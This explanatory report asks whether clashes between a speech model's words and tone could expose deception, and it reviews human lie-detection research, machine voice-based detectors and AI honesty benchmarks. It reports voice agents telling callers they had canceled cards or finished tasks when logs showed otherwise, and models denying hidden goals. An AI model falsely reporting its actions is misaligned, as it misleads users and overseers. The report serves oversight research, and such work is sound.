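# Can mismatches between what a speech model says and how it sounds reveal deception?

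## The idea that a voice can betray a lie

A speech model is an AI model that answers a person aloud in a synthetic voice. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from separate programs for separate speech tasks toward general models of this kind. Besides words, a spoken reply has pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm, which linguists call prosody.

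People have long believed that a liar's voice can reveal the lie. If something similar were true of speech models, an overseer (the person or program that checks on the model) could treat a mismatch between a model's words and its voice, or between either of them and its internal state, as a warning of deception. No published study seems to have tested whether a speech model's own voice can reveal deception in this way, so the evidence has to come from related work on human liars, on models that listen to speech, and on the internal states of models.

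An overseer of voice agents would have to catch false claims like those found in *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which put eleven agents through 3,300 simulated calls to a bank's card desk. On one call, the agent told the customer that it had canceled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but its action log showed only one replacement order and no cancellation. A conservative review of the failed checks found at least 27 such mismatches between what an agent said and what the log showed, across ten of the eleven agents.

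The benchmark did not grade tone. If the agent had paused before the word "canceled" and its voice had dropped, what could an overseer have inferred?

On its own, the pause is very weak evidence of a lie. The log proves that the statement was false. The pause might mean that the model represented the statement as false while making it, but it might also come from a slow connection or from a habit of speech that the model picked up from recordings of people. An overseer who has the log hardly needs the pause. A vocal cue would be more useful to someone who can't check the statement, as callers usually can't. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, a later benchmark about utility bills by Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), the simulated caller heard assurances but had no way to see the account. It declared its goal met on 2,072 calls, and 1,122 of those (54.2%) failed verification.

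### Deception, error and three kinds of mismatch

A false statement can be an honest mistake, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate lying from inaccuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. A model is lying if it says something that differs from its own belief and intends the listener to accept it, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the facts. The researchers first give the model a prompt that pushes it toward a false answer. To find out what it believes, they then ask about the same point three times without that pressure and check that the replies agree. They compare those replies with what the model said under pressure.

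The agent at the card desk could be either deceptive or mistaken. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) distinguishes between producing a request to an outside service, sending it, and establishing what happened. An agent that planned a cancellation but never sent it, then treated the plan as a finished action, would be wrong without being deceptive.

Researchers disagree about whether deception needs intent. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by its effects instead. A signal is deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief at odds with the sender's own, and the receiver acts on that belief in a way that could benefit the sender. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) also set intent aside and look only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Both definitions compare what the model conveys with what it represents. This report builds on that comparison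 and uses "deception" to mean causing someone to believe what the speaker represents as false.

Tone of voice can help deceive a listener. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) quotes a definition of deception from psychology that covers emotional as well as factual information, and nonverbal as well as verbal means, then leaves out the emotional and nonverbal parts when it adapts the definition to language models. This omission matters little for a model that writes, but a speech model could say only true things about a failed payment in a voice so relaxed that the caller assumes the payment went through.

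Three different gaps come up in this subject, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A word-tone mismatch occurs when a voice expresses something at odds with the meaning of the words, such as when an assistant says "I'm completely sure" in a halting, rising voice. Anyone listening can in principle hear the mismatch.

In a text-audio mismatch, the words a listener hears differ from the text that the model generated alongside them. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents, checks for such mismatches, such as an agent misreading a confirmation code aloud. Finding them requires both the text and the audio. Some speech models produce no such text, so the test can only check whether those agents spoke key details from the conversation correctly.

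A state-output mismatch is a conflict between a model's internal representation and what it says or how it sounds. In an example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, two text models deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. The same denial is a lie from one model and honest from the other, so reading it can't show which model is lying.

Only the state-output mismatch comes close to the definition of deception, and it is hidden from outside observers. The other two mismatches are observable, but a model could lie in a voice that fits its words perfectly, and a misread code may be a simple error. Either one helps detect deception only if it is evidence of a state-output mismatch. It would then be an honesty signal, which is an observable feature that changes the odds that a statement is sincere.

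### The leakage hypothesis

The scientific version of the folk belief began with faces, hands and feet. In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) used films of psychiatric interviews to study why patients who controlled their words might still give something away. They distinguished leakage, which reveals the hidden information, from deception clues, which reveal only that the person is hiding something. A patient who talks pleasantly while making a fist may be leaking anger. Restless legs show that a patient is uncomfortable, but not why.

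Ekman and Friesen based their explanation on feedback. A liar has to suppress the true signs and usually put false ones in their place, and doing either well requires knowing what one's body is doing. People learn this largely from each other. Listeners watch faces and comment on them, so everyone gets years of practice at managing their face, but almost nobody comments on feet. Ekman and Friesen therefore predicted that the legs and feet would leak the most, and that the face would mislead observers the most, apart from expressions too brief for most people to notice. More generally, the leakage hypothesis is that a concealed state shows itself in a channel the speaker controls poorly.

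Ekman and Friesen offered suggestive evidence, though they said their studies did not directly test the theory. In one film, a patient claimed to be recovering but was still very upset. Eighteen observers watched only her head and 28 watched only her body, all without sound. Half of the head group described her as friendly, compared with 14% of the body group, while 79% of the body group called her excitable, compared with 22% of the head group. Large majorities of both groups also called her anxious, which the theory had not predicted for the head group. Ekman and Friesen attributed this to her breaking into tears near the end of the film.

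Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues (1982) later compared the voice with the face in *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception*. They had 60 students describe people they knew, sometimes truthfully, sometimes concealing their feelings and sometimes faking the opposite ones. Nine judges then tried to identify which of the three each student was doing. They were right 41% of the time when they heard only the tone of voice, with the words filtered to be unintelligible, and 38% of the time when they saw only the face. Guessing would give 33%. This fits the idea that people control their tone less well than their facial expression, though the difference is small.

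The idea that a voice can betray a lie depends on an assumption that the National Academies chapter *Hiding and Detecting Deception* spells out: knowingly lying puts a person in a different psychological state from telling the truth, and that state affects how they speak and move.

Ekman and Friesen expected leakage to shrink, and perhaps partly disappear, once people learned where to look for it. They also thought that trained actors and other practised performers leak little, because these performers have had feedback that other people lack. A speech model's closest equivalent to this feedback is its training. If a developer corrected a model's words but ignored its tone, the tone might leak what the words hide, as people's feet can. A model that was also trained to sound assured would be more like an actor and would leak less.

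### Four mechanisms, and what a machine would need

Leakage describes where a hidden state might show, but not why lying should change a voice. Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal proposed four reasons in 1981, which *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (Spence, Villar and Arciuli, 2012) summarises as arousal, emotion, mental effort and attempted control. Each reason rests on some fact about people, which raises the question of what the matching fact about a machine would be.

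Of the four mechanisms, arousal depends most directly on the body. Lying makes many people anxious, anxiety tightens the vocal tract, and the tension raises the pitch. A speech model has no vocal tract, so this mechanism would apply only if some internal quantity rose when the model said what it represents as false, and that quantity influenced the pitch of the generated speech. A model might conceivably learn such a link from recordings of nervous people, but learning how they sound would not be enough, because the model's own deception would have to trigger the pattern.

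Emotion overlaps with arousal but is more specific. A liar may feel fear of getting caught, guilt, or pleasure in the trick. For the theory to apply to a speech model, deceiving must activate an internal representation that functions like guilt or fear and affects the voice, whether or not the model feels anything. That representation must also stay mostly inactive during honest speech, a condition that is hard to meet even in people. In the Paul Ekman Group's *How The Voice Can Betray Lies*, Ekman warns that raised pitch alone is not a sign of deceit, since innocent people also get frightened, angry or excited. An honest model delivering bad news in a suitably troubled voice would raise the same problem.

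The third mechanism, mental effort, affects timing. Inventing a story and keeping it consistent is hard, so an unprepared liar tends to answer later and speak more slowly, though preparation can reverse the effect on speed. For a machine to show the same signs, deception would have to take more computation than honesty, and the extra computation would have to delay or disrupt its speech. Neither condition is guaranteed. A system that uses the same amount of computation for every fragment of sound would show no such signs, however complicated the lie, while one that reasons at length before it speaks might. Even then, the overseer would need to know what is normal for that system, because delays differ between systems for reasons unrelated to honesty. In Meyer and colleagues' banking test, the median delay before a reply ranged from 1.19 seconds for one agent to 15.95 seconds for another.

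Attempted control differs from the others because the effort to hide cues produces a cue of its own. A liar trying not to look nervous may come across as stiff or flat, or may control one channel and neglect another. A machine would produce this kind of cue only if some process adjusted its delivery because it was deceiving, and did so imperfectly. If a model always speaks in the same smooth customer-service voice, its flatness carries no information about deception, because it is present in true and false sentences alike.

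The mechanisms could change the voice in opposite directions. Arousal might make it livelier and control might flatten it, so a theorist can explain either result after the fact. A sensible test of a speech model would therefore specify the expected change in advance.

### How to tell whether a cue is any good

Researchers report the strength of a cue in several ways, and the numbers can make a cue seem stronger than it is. Effect size d is the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual cases spread around the average. If someone measured the pitch of many lies and many truths, a d of 0 would mean that the two averages were equal, and a d of 1 would mean that the average lie was one standard deviation higher than the average truth, with a good deal of overlap between the two groups.

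For equal numbers of truths and lies, d converts into a rate of correct guesses:

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The formula assumes that both groups form bell curves of equal width. The best rule is then to put the cut-off halfway between the two averages and call everything beyond it a lie. Each average is d/2 standard deviations from the cut-off, so a share Φ(d/2) of each group falls on the correct side. With d = 1 the rule is right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Spence and colleagues cite an earlier pooled analysis of human liars in which d was 0.268 for pitch and 0.177 for the delay before answering. Those values give accuracies of about 55% and 54%.

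AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truth. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), so it is about 0.58 for the pitch cue. For comparison, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested ways of catching text agents that falsely reported finishing a task. AI judges that read the transcripts scored no higher than 0.65 on customer-service tasks, largely because confident closing language led them to accept false reports. A simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83.

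Neither figure takes account of the base rate, the share of all statements that are lies. Advani counted 616 false announcements in 9,876 runs, or 6.2%. Some of those were surely mistakes, but this calculation treats them all as lies. A program that never flagged anything would be right almost 94% of the time and would catch no lies. A cue as strong as pitch is in people, with the halfway cut-off, would flag about 55% of the lies and about 45% of the truths. Because truths are much more common, only 7.6% of the flagged statements would be lies, compared with 6.2% of all statements. A detector with an AUROC of 0.83, which corresponds to about 75% accuracy on equal numbers of lies and truths, would do better, but five out of six statements it flagged would still be honest. At that base rate, an overseer could reasonably use such a flag to choose which calls to check against the log, but it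 would be foolish to treat it as proof.

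## Pooled studies of human liars and human judges

Most experiments on human lying follow a similar plan, which Hartwig and Bond (2011) describe in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* Volunteers, typically college students, tell the truth or lie about their opinions or about something they saw or did. Researchers measure how the true and false statements differ, and often play the recordings to other volunteers, who guess which ones are lies. A single experiment usually has few speakers, so chance can easily create or hide a difference. Psychologists therefore rely on meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies.

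### How liars sound

The standard meta-analysis of liars' behavior is *Cues to deception* (2003), in which Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues from 120 samples of speakers. They expressed each estimate as an effect size d, which is positive if speakers showed more of the cue when lying, and averaged the estimates for each cue, giving larger studies more weight.

Most of the 158 cues had little or no connection with lying. Among those that several studies had measured, the median size of d was about 0.10. A rule based on such a cue would be right 52% of the time with equal numbers of lies and truths. The cues that a listener could hear did slightly better or slightly worse than that:

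| Cue | What it describes | d | Estimates | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepant or ambivalent | The speaker seems inconsistent, for example in face and voice | 0.34 | 7 | 57% |
| Verbal and vocal uncertainty | The speaker seems unsure or unassertive | 0.30 | 10 | 56% |
| Vocal tension | The voice sounds strained | 0.26 | 10 | 55% |
| Pitch | The voice is higher | 0.21 | 12 | 54% |
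| Speech rate | The speaker talks faster | 0.07 | 23 | 51% |
| Response latency | The speaker takes longer to begin an answer | 0.02 | 32 | 50% |

The last column applies the conversion Φ(d/2) to each effect size, again for equal numbers of lies and truths.

The pitch and tension results fit the arousal mechanism. The timing results are harder to explain by mental effort, since the average effect on delay across 32 estimates was almost exactly zero. The effects for rehearsed and unrehearsed liars may cancel out in that average, but a listener who doesn't know whether a speaker has rehearsed can't learn much from a pause.

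DePaulo and colleagues found that liars' stories contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as self-corrections and admissions of having forgotten something. Hartwig and Bond note that fidgeting, blushing and speech disturbances had no systematic link with deception, although many people take them for signs of a nervous liar. A speaker who stumbles and backtracks may just be trying to get the story right.

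This research comes closest to testing for a mismatch with the "discrepant or ambivalent" cue. The cue covers speakers who seemed ambivalent or whose communication seemed internally inconsistent, including those whose face and voice appeared to convey different things. Liars gave this impression more often than truth-tellers, and the effect was larger than the one for pitch.

That is mildly encouraging for the mismatch idea. The cue was an overall impression rather than a measurement of the voice, and it did not isolate conflict between words and tone. It would also cover someone whose face and voice disagreed, or someone who sounded torn about what they were describing. The effect size, d = 0.34, rests on only seven estimates. Taken at face value, it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60. If 6.2% of statements were lies, as in the earlier example of agents that falsely announced success,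 8% of the statements flagged by this cue would be lies.

Sporer and Schwandt (2006) covered nine speech behaviors in their meta-analysis, *Paraverbal indicators of deception*. They found that lies went with higher pitch, longer delays, more speech errors and shorter messages. All four links were reliable when every study counted equally, but when larger studies counted for more, only two of the nine behaviors were reliably linked to lying. Many of the links also varied with the content of the lie, the liar's preparation and motivation, and how researchers defined and measured the behavior.

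Both meta-analyses found that pitch rises a little when people lie, but their findings on delay differ. Sporer and Schwandt thought that a theory based on working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind, might best explain their findings. The averages in *Cues to deception* give that theory less support. Sporer and Schwandt also warned practitioners against using these indicators to judge whether someone was telling the truth, because the effects were small and inconsistent.

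### Why the true effects may be smaller still

A meta-analysis has the faults of the studies it pools. Timothy Luke (2019) argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* that publication bias, small numbers of estimates, and low statistical power (a low chance of detecting a real effect) could make deception cues look much larger than they are.

Small samples and selective publication can together exaggerate a cue to deception. Suppose that liars' voices differ from truth-tellers' on some measure, with d = 0.2, and that a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The measured d has to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. That will happen only about one time in ten, and when it does, the study will report an effect at least three times the true size. If journals mostly publish significant results, the average of the published studies will be far above 0.2. Selective publication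 can also make a useless cue look real, because some studies of it will reach significance by chance. Adding more studies helps if they include the unsuccessful ones, but many deception cues have only a handful of estimates, so one or two lucky results can dominate the average.

Luke used Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer generates many artificial studies with a known true effect, to see what pooled results would look like under various conditions. He concluded that the existing literature contained too little information to determine whether any given cue to deception was real or a false positive.

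Sporer and Schwandt's results match what this account predicts. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so publication bias inflates their results the most, and weighting all studies equally gives them more influence. Suspiciously, the number of reliable cues drops from four to two when larger studies get more weight. This pattern doesn't prove bias, though, since small and large studies may also differ in what their participants lied about.

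*Cues to deception* also contains a distortion in the opposite direction. When a report gave no number for a cue beyond noting that the difference was not significant, DePaulo and colleagues entered the result as zero. If the true differences were small but positive, these zeros would pull the averages down. Nobody can say exactly how the two distortions balance out for a particular cue. The figure of 0.34 for the discrepant or ambivalent cue, based on seven estimates, is best read as a rough guess, and it would not be surprising if a large new study found something much closer to zero.

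### How well people judge

Measuring cues one at a time might miss something that a human listener picks up. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) assessed people's overall ability to detect deception by pooling 206 reports covering 24,483 judges and 6,651 messages. It excluded studies in which the judges had training, knew the speaker beforehand or could use an aid such as a polygraph. In a typical study, 41 people each judged one message from each of 16 strangers, and a typical message lasted 52 seconds.

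The judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. More than three quarters of the groups of judges beat 50%, but fewer than one in seven beat 60%, and the best group reached 73%. Much of the spread between groups came from chance. Hartwig and Bond add that people who assess credibility for a living did no better than anyone else.

Bond and DePaulo also report an effect size of about 0.40 for average accuracy, but this is not comparable with the figures for pitch or tension because it mostly measures the gap between lies and truths against differences among judges. A judge who is right 54% of the time will look distinctly better than chance if nearly all judges score between 50% and 58%. They also calculated d′, which measures how far apart lies and truths seemed to the judges. Its average was 0.24, which the conversion formula turns into 55%. So a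 person who hears and usually also sees a stranger talk for most of a minute does about as well as a rule that relies on pitch alone.

The judges accepted 61% of the truths but caught only 48% of the lies, because they called most messages true. The deception researcher Timothy Levine calls this truth bias, a tendency to presume that others are honest whether or not they are. He measures it as the share of all messages that judges call honest. Truth bias makes people more accurate on truths than on lies, a gap known as the veracity effect.

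Levine's reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), concentrates on this effect and on the fact that experiments nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths. His broader truth-default theory holds that people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. The mix of lies and truths then matters a great deal. If a share p of all messages are lies, and judges keep the same habits, their overall accuracy is:

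accuracy = 0.61 × (1 − p) + 0.48 × p

The judges' overall accuracy is about 54% when lies and truths are equally common. It would be 48% if every message were a lie, and about 60% if only 6.2% were lies. In that last case, accuracy would be higher because the judges would hear more honest statements, which they tend to believe anyway, and not because they had become better at telling lies from truths. When they called a statement a lie, they would be right about one time in 13, because they would also doubt 39% of the far more numerous honest statements.

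For someone overseeing voice agents, an accusation of deception would therefore be less useful than the 54% suggests, and a listener who trusted the agents would be right more than 54% of the time.

### Does hearing the voice add anything to the words?

If tone reveals what the words conceal, people who hear a statement should judge its truthfulness more accurately than people who read it. Bond and DePaulo collected 50 studies in which researchers varied the medium, so that some judges watched silent video, some listened to audio, some watched video with sound, and some read a transcript.

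Across all the studies, judges were least accurate with silent video, at 50.5%, compared with 53.0% for audio alone and 54.0% for audio and video together. Within experiments, judges were also more accurate with audio than with silent video, by 0.37 standard deviations across 34 direct comparisons. Adding video to audio made no significant difference.

An audio recording contains the speaker's words as well as the voice. Judges also did better with transcripts than with silent video, by 0.28 across ten comparisons, and their results with transcripts and audio did not differ significantly. Most of the advantage of hearing a liar may therefore come from learning what the liar said. The nonsignificant difference doesn't rule out a contribution from tone, and the experiment by Zuckerman and colleagues described earlier, in which judges heard tone with the words filtered out, suggests that tone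 carries some information. If so, listeners may get much of the same information from the words, or may fail to use tone when they can also hear the words.

The content of a statement seems to reveal more about deception than the voice does. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of verbal cues, cites an effect of 0.55 for the total number of details in a statement, with truth-tellers giving more. That corresponds to 61% correct guesses, better than any vocal cue in *Cues to deception* would give. A transcript also preserves this cue completely.

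Judges were clearly more trusting of audio messages, calling 59% of them true, compared with 52% of silent videos. Bond and DePaulo attribute this to a largely visual stereotype of liars. A person who looks tormented seems to be lying, whatever the reason for the torment, and a listener can't see it. They also tested Ekman and Friesen's prediction that the body reveals deception better than the face. Judges who saw only the body did no better than judges who saw only the face, and neither group could tell lies from truths.

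Judges did somewhat better when they had seen or heard the speaker before. In 21 comparisons, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who had not. This supports the common advice to compare how people are behaving with how they normally behave. An overseer could do this more thoroughly with a speech model, which can produce thousands of recordings, than with a person, but the gain in people was under four percentage points.

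### Wrong beliefs or weak cues?

People might detect lies poorly because they rely on the wrong cues, as surveys suggest. Hartwig and Bond describe a study of 58 countries in which the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, but averted gaze is not a valid sign of lying. Training could fix the problem if wrong beliefs cause it, but would help little if liars and truth-tellers behave almost alike.

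Hartwig and Bond separated these explanations using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people use observable cues to judge things they can't observe directly. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with actual lying, and a utilization, which is its correlation with the judge's verdict. For example, truth-tellers give more details, so the correlation between details and lying is −0.20. Judges use this cue in the right direction: they tend to believe detailed accounts, and the correlation between details and a verdict of "lie" is −0.37.

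Leaving aside a term for anything that the measured cues don't capture, the model breaks accuracy down as follows:

accuracy ≈ G × R(speaker) × R(judge)

Here accuracy is the correlation between actual lying and the judge's verdicts. R(speaker) is how well the best combination of cues predicts lying, R(judge) is how well the best combination predicts the verdicts, and G is how closely the two sets of predictions match. A judge with very wrong beliefs about the cues would have a low G. But even if G is 1 and the judge applies the cues with perfect consistency, accuracy can't rise above 0.3 if the cues predict lying with a correlation of only 0.3.

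Judges' errors seem to come mostly from the weakness of the cues to deception. Across 66 cues in 153 samples, verdicts correlated only weakly with eye contact (−0.15), although people in surveys often say that liars avoid it. Verdicts correlated much more strongly with whether the speaker seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). The cues that predicted verdicts were largely similar to those that predicted lying, with correlations of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. In the final analysis, predictions of verdicts based on the cues very closely matched predictions of lying. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues. They expected more improvement from making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, for instance through the way an interviewer asks questions, than from teaching judges which cues are valid.

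The effect size of 0.34 for discrepant or ambivalent speakers is equivalent to a correlation with lying of about 0.17, assuming equal numbers of lies and truths. The correlation between ambivalence and being judged a liar was 0.49, nearly three times as large. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different collections of studies, and because a judge who already suspects a lie may hear ambivalence as a result. Still, it suggests that people already treat inconsistency as a sign of lying and give it much more weight than they should. Listeners could therefore distrust an honest speech model just because its delivery is slightly odd.

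### Can a combination of cues do better?

Defenders of behavioral lie detection object that competent investigators look for several signs that appear together, preferably in response to a particular question, rather than relying on a single cue. On this view, the average effect of each sign on its own is a poor measure of the whole cluster.

Statistically, this is a fair point. If several cues are independent of one another, the best combination of them has an effect size equal to the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes. For the four strongest vocal cues in the table above, that gives:

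√(0.34² + 0.30² + 0.26² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.56

This corresponds to 61% correct guesses, compared with 57% for the best of the four cues alone. The 61% is probably too high, because the cues partly repeat the same information. Someone with a tense voice is likely to have a higher pitch as well, and someone who sounds uncertain may also seem ambivalent. The calculation also takes the published effect sizes at face value, and Luke's simulations give good reason to doubt them.

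Hartwig and Bond's 2014 meta-analysis, *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, found that statistical combinations of cues could classify statements correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 54% for human judges. This shows that liars' behavior contains more information than people extract from it. An accuracy of 68% is equivalent to a single cue with an effect size (d) of about 0.94, or about ten independent cues with d = 0.3 each.

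However, these combinations could include what people said and how they moved, so 68% is not a measure of what the voice reveals. A researcher who builds a formula also knows which statements are lies and can choose the weights that separate them best, while a human judge has to decide without that knowledge. Weights chosen for one group of speakers tend to work less well on the next, so formulas and machine classifiers both need to be evaluated on people whose data weren't used to set the weights.

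If the 68% accuracy carried over to new speakers and was the same for lies and truths, and 6.2% of statements were lies, about one in eight flagged statements would be a lie.

### Do high stakes make lies easier to hear?

The defenders also object that the lies in these experiments carried low stakes. A student who lies about a film to earn course credit has little to fear or feel guilty about. If leakage comes from strong emotion, the students may have had none to leak, and the small average effects would be weak evidence about a suspect in a murder inquiry.

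*Cues to deception* supports part of this argument. Cues were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed and when the lies concerned transgressions. They were especially pronounced when success reflected on the speaker's identity, for example when the experimenter described lying well as a sign of ability, and less so when the reward was material, such as money.

Stronger cues ought to make lies easier to catch, but Bond and DePaulo's evidence for this is mixed. In 42 comparisons from 20 experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, judges told lies from truths better when the speakers were motivated, but only by 0.17 standard deviations. Across the whole literature, judges were right 53.4% of the time with unmotivated speakers and 53.9% with motivated ones, not a significant difference. The experiments that varied motivation are better evidence about its effect, because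 studies with and without motivated speakers may differ in many other ways.

Bond and DePaulo offer a reason why raising the stakes may not help much. An honest person who badly wants to be believed also has something to fear, and may resemble the stereotype of a liar. In silent video, motivation lowered the share of speakers that judges called truthful from 54% to 47%. In audio, it had no significant effect on how truthful the speakers sounded. Judges either could not reliably hear the pressure in a speaker's voice or did not change their verdicts because of it.

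Liars seem to overestimate how much they give away. For *Why Don't People Lie More*, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, recorded students telling the truth about one news event and lying about another. They paid the speakers to be convincing and paid online viewers to guess correctly. The speakers expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but the viewers did little better than chance.

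None of these experiments reproduces the fear of prison, so the defenders can still argue that a decisive test needs higher stakes. Real cases have higher stakes, but researchers must establish independently who was lying, and they can rarely compare the same person's lies and truths under equal pressure. Without honest speakers who are just as frightened, a study can't show whether a strained voice comes from lying or from fear.

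## Machine lie detectors tested on human speech

People may fail to use information that a voice contains. A computer can measure hundreds of features of every answer, including many that no listener would notice, and learn from labelled examples how to weigh them. Researchers have reported accuracies of 75% or more for some of these detectors, compared with about 54% for human judges. How much such a figure can be trusted depends on how the researchers decided which statements were lies and how similar the test recordings were to the training recordings.

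### From recording to verdict

The usual method has five steps. Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, in *Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues* (2018), carried them out as follows:

1. Record people lying and telling the truth. The recordings came from the Columbia X-Cultural Deception Corpus, in which 340 native speakers of English or Mandarin interviewed each other in English. A curtain kept the partners from seeing each other. Each person answered 24 questions about their life, such as what their father did for a living, and gave false answers to a random half of them.
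2. Label the answers. Everyone had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, so the researchers knew which answers were meant to be false.
3. Turn the sound into numbers. Software traced the pitch, loudness and other properties of the voice through each answer, then summarised each trace with figures such as its average and its maximum. This gave 384 numbers per answer.
4. Train a classifier. The best one was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort answers by asking a series of questions about the numbers. The forest combines their verdicts.
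5. Test it on answers it has not seen. The researchers used 80% of the 7,878 answers for training and 20% for testing, with equal numbers of truths and lies.

The forest was right 74.7% of the time using only the voice in a person's first reply to each question. The human interviewers were right 56.75% of the time. Adding the replies to follow-up questions did not improve the forest's accuracy.

This result is surprisingly good, given how weak the individual cues were. Levitan and colleagues compared eight familiar voice features, and only maximum pitch and maximum loudness differed reliably between lies and truths across all speakers. Their statistics for maximum pitch imply an effect size d of about 0.10. If independent cues simply added up, reaching 75% accuracy would take roughly 170 cues of that strength. A random forest can use combinations of features that this calculation ignores,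 so the result is possible, but it needs a demanding test.

The test may have been too easy. Levitan and colleagues describe dividing the answers between training and testing, but don't mention keeping each speaker's answers in only one of the two sets. Since each person gave up to 24 answers, the forest's training data probably included most of the test speakers. Recognising a voice would not be enough to identify lies, because everyone lied on half the questions, but the forest could have learned how particular people sound when they lie. The 75% is therefore better evidence about speakers whose lies were included in training than about strangers. An overseer might be able to collect known lies from a speech model for training, though these examples could become outdated whenever the developer retrained the model.

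### Trouble with the labels

People who lie about something usually say some true things too, which makes their speech harder to label. In *Distinguishing Deceptive from Non-Deceptive Speech* (2005), Hirschberg, Benus and colleagues gave 32 people a series of tasks, then offered them a chance at $100 if they could convince an interviewer that their scores matched those of top entrepreneurs. Someone who falsely claimed to have done well might support the claim with a true story about playing varsity basketball, so the speakers used hidden pedals to mark each reply as true or false.

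A program that called every statement true would have been wrong 39.8% of the time. A classifier using about 150 features of the voice was wrong 38.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% for one using the words and 37.2% for one using both. Adding information about individual speakers cut the error rate to 33.6%. However, that information included how each person's use of "um" and "uh" differed between lies and truths, which an investigator could learn only after establishing which of the person's statements were lies.

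The later Columbia corpus replaced the pedals with T and F keys. In *Hybrid Acoustic-Lexical Deep Learning Approach for Deception Detection* (2017), Mendels, Levitan and colleagues tried to match the key presses to short stretches of speech, but could clearly label only 56.6% of the stretches. On a balanced sample of those stretches, their published results imply accuracies of about 64% for the voice, 60% for the words and 66% for a network that used both. This is one of the few comparisons in which the voice was more accurate than the words, but the median stretch was only three words long, so the word-based models had little text to use.

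The two corpora give opposite results for one of the best-known signs of lying. In 2005, Hirschberg and colleagues were surprised to find that "um" and "uh" were more common in true statements than in false ones. Chen, Levitan and colleagues, in *Acoustic-Prosodic and Lexical Cues to Deception and Trust* (2020), found the opposite in the later corpus, where these fillers were the most reliable sign of lying among the speech disfluencies they measured. A detector that learned the rule from one corpus would therefore apply the wrong rule to the other.

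The design of a corpus can also reveal which answers are lies. *The INTERSPEECH 2016 computational paralinguistics challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2016) invited teams to detect lies in recordings of 72 students, some of whom had pretended to steal an exam key. An animated interviewer asked everyone ten background questions, which they answered truthfully, and then asked about the theft, when only the thieves lied.

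The organisers' own detector used 6,373 features of the voice and scored 68.3%. The score averages the share of lies caught and the share of truths cleared, so guessing gives 50%. But every lie in the data is an answer about the theft, not about the student's background. If each student contributed ten background answers, a rule that flagged every answer about the theft would score about 82% without distinguishing the thieves from the innocent students. Even innocent people may well sound different when they answer an accusation than when they talk about their background, so some of the 68.3% could come from the topic.

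Montacié and Caraty (2016) used this structure openly in *Prosodic Cues and Answer Type Detection for the Deception Sub-Challenge*, combining timing measures with the type of answer, such as an opinion or a denial of the offence. Their detector improved on the official baseline by 13.0% on the development data, which teams could use to tune their systems, but by only 3.8% on the final test data.

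### The voice compared with the words and the face

Researchers can find out what the voice adds by training the same kind of detector on different channels of the same recordings. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hidden in Plain Sight* with two sets of videos. The first, the Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D), contains 320 laboratory videos of people describing someone they like or dislike, half of them truthful and half deceptive. The second contains 121 clips from real trials.

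The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent neural network, which processes a recording in sequence, and a convolutional one, which detects short local patterns. Each network was trained on three quarters of the clips and tested on the remaining quarter, and this was repeated until every quarter had been the test set once. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

| Videos | Network | Words | Voice | Picture | All three |
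|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Recurrent | 65.9% | 62.2% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| Laboratory | Convolutional | 64.1% | 60.4% | 54.1% | 60.4% |
| Courtroom | Recurrent | 69.4% | 68.0% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| Courtroom | Convolutional | 64.5% | 60.9% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

On the laboratory videos, judging by voice was more accurate than guessing but slightly less accurate than judging by words. With only 320 videos, each figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the gap between words and voice could be due to chance. If a clash between words and tone revealed lies, a network that received both might be expected to do better than one that received only the words. The last column shows that both networks did worse. This result doesn't support the idea, but it doesn't rule it out, since 320 videos may be too few for a network to learn what a clash sounds like.

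The combination did much better on the courtroom clips, where almost all of the improvement came from the visual input. Miah and colleagues suggest that the courtroom lies were unrehearsed and showed in fleeting expressions and movements, while people in the laboratory could mask the signs. A less flattering explanation starts with the labels.

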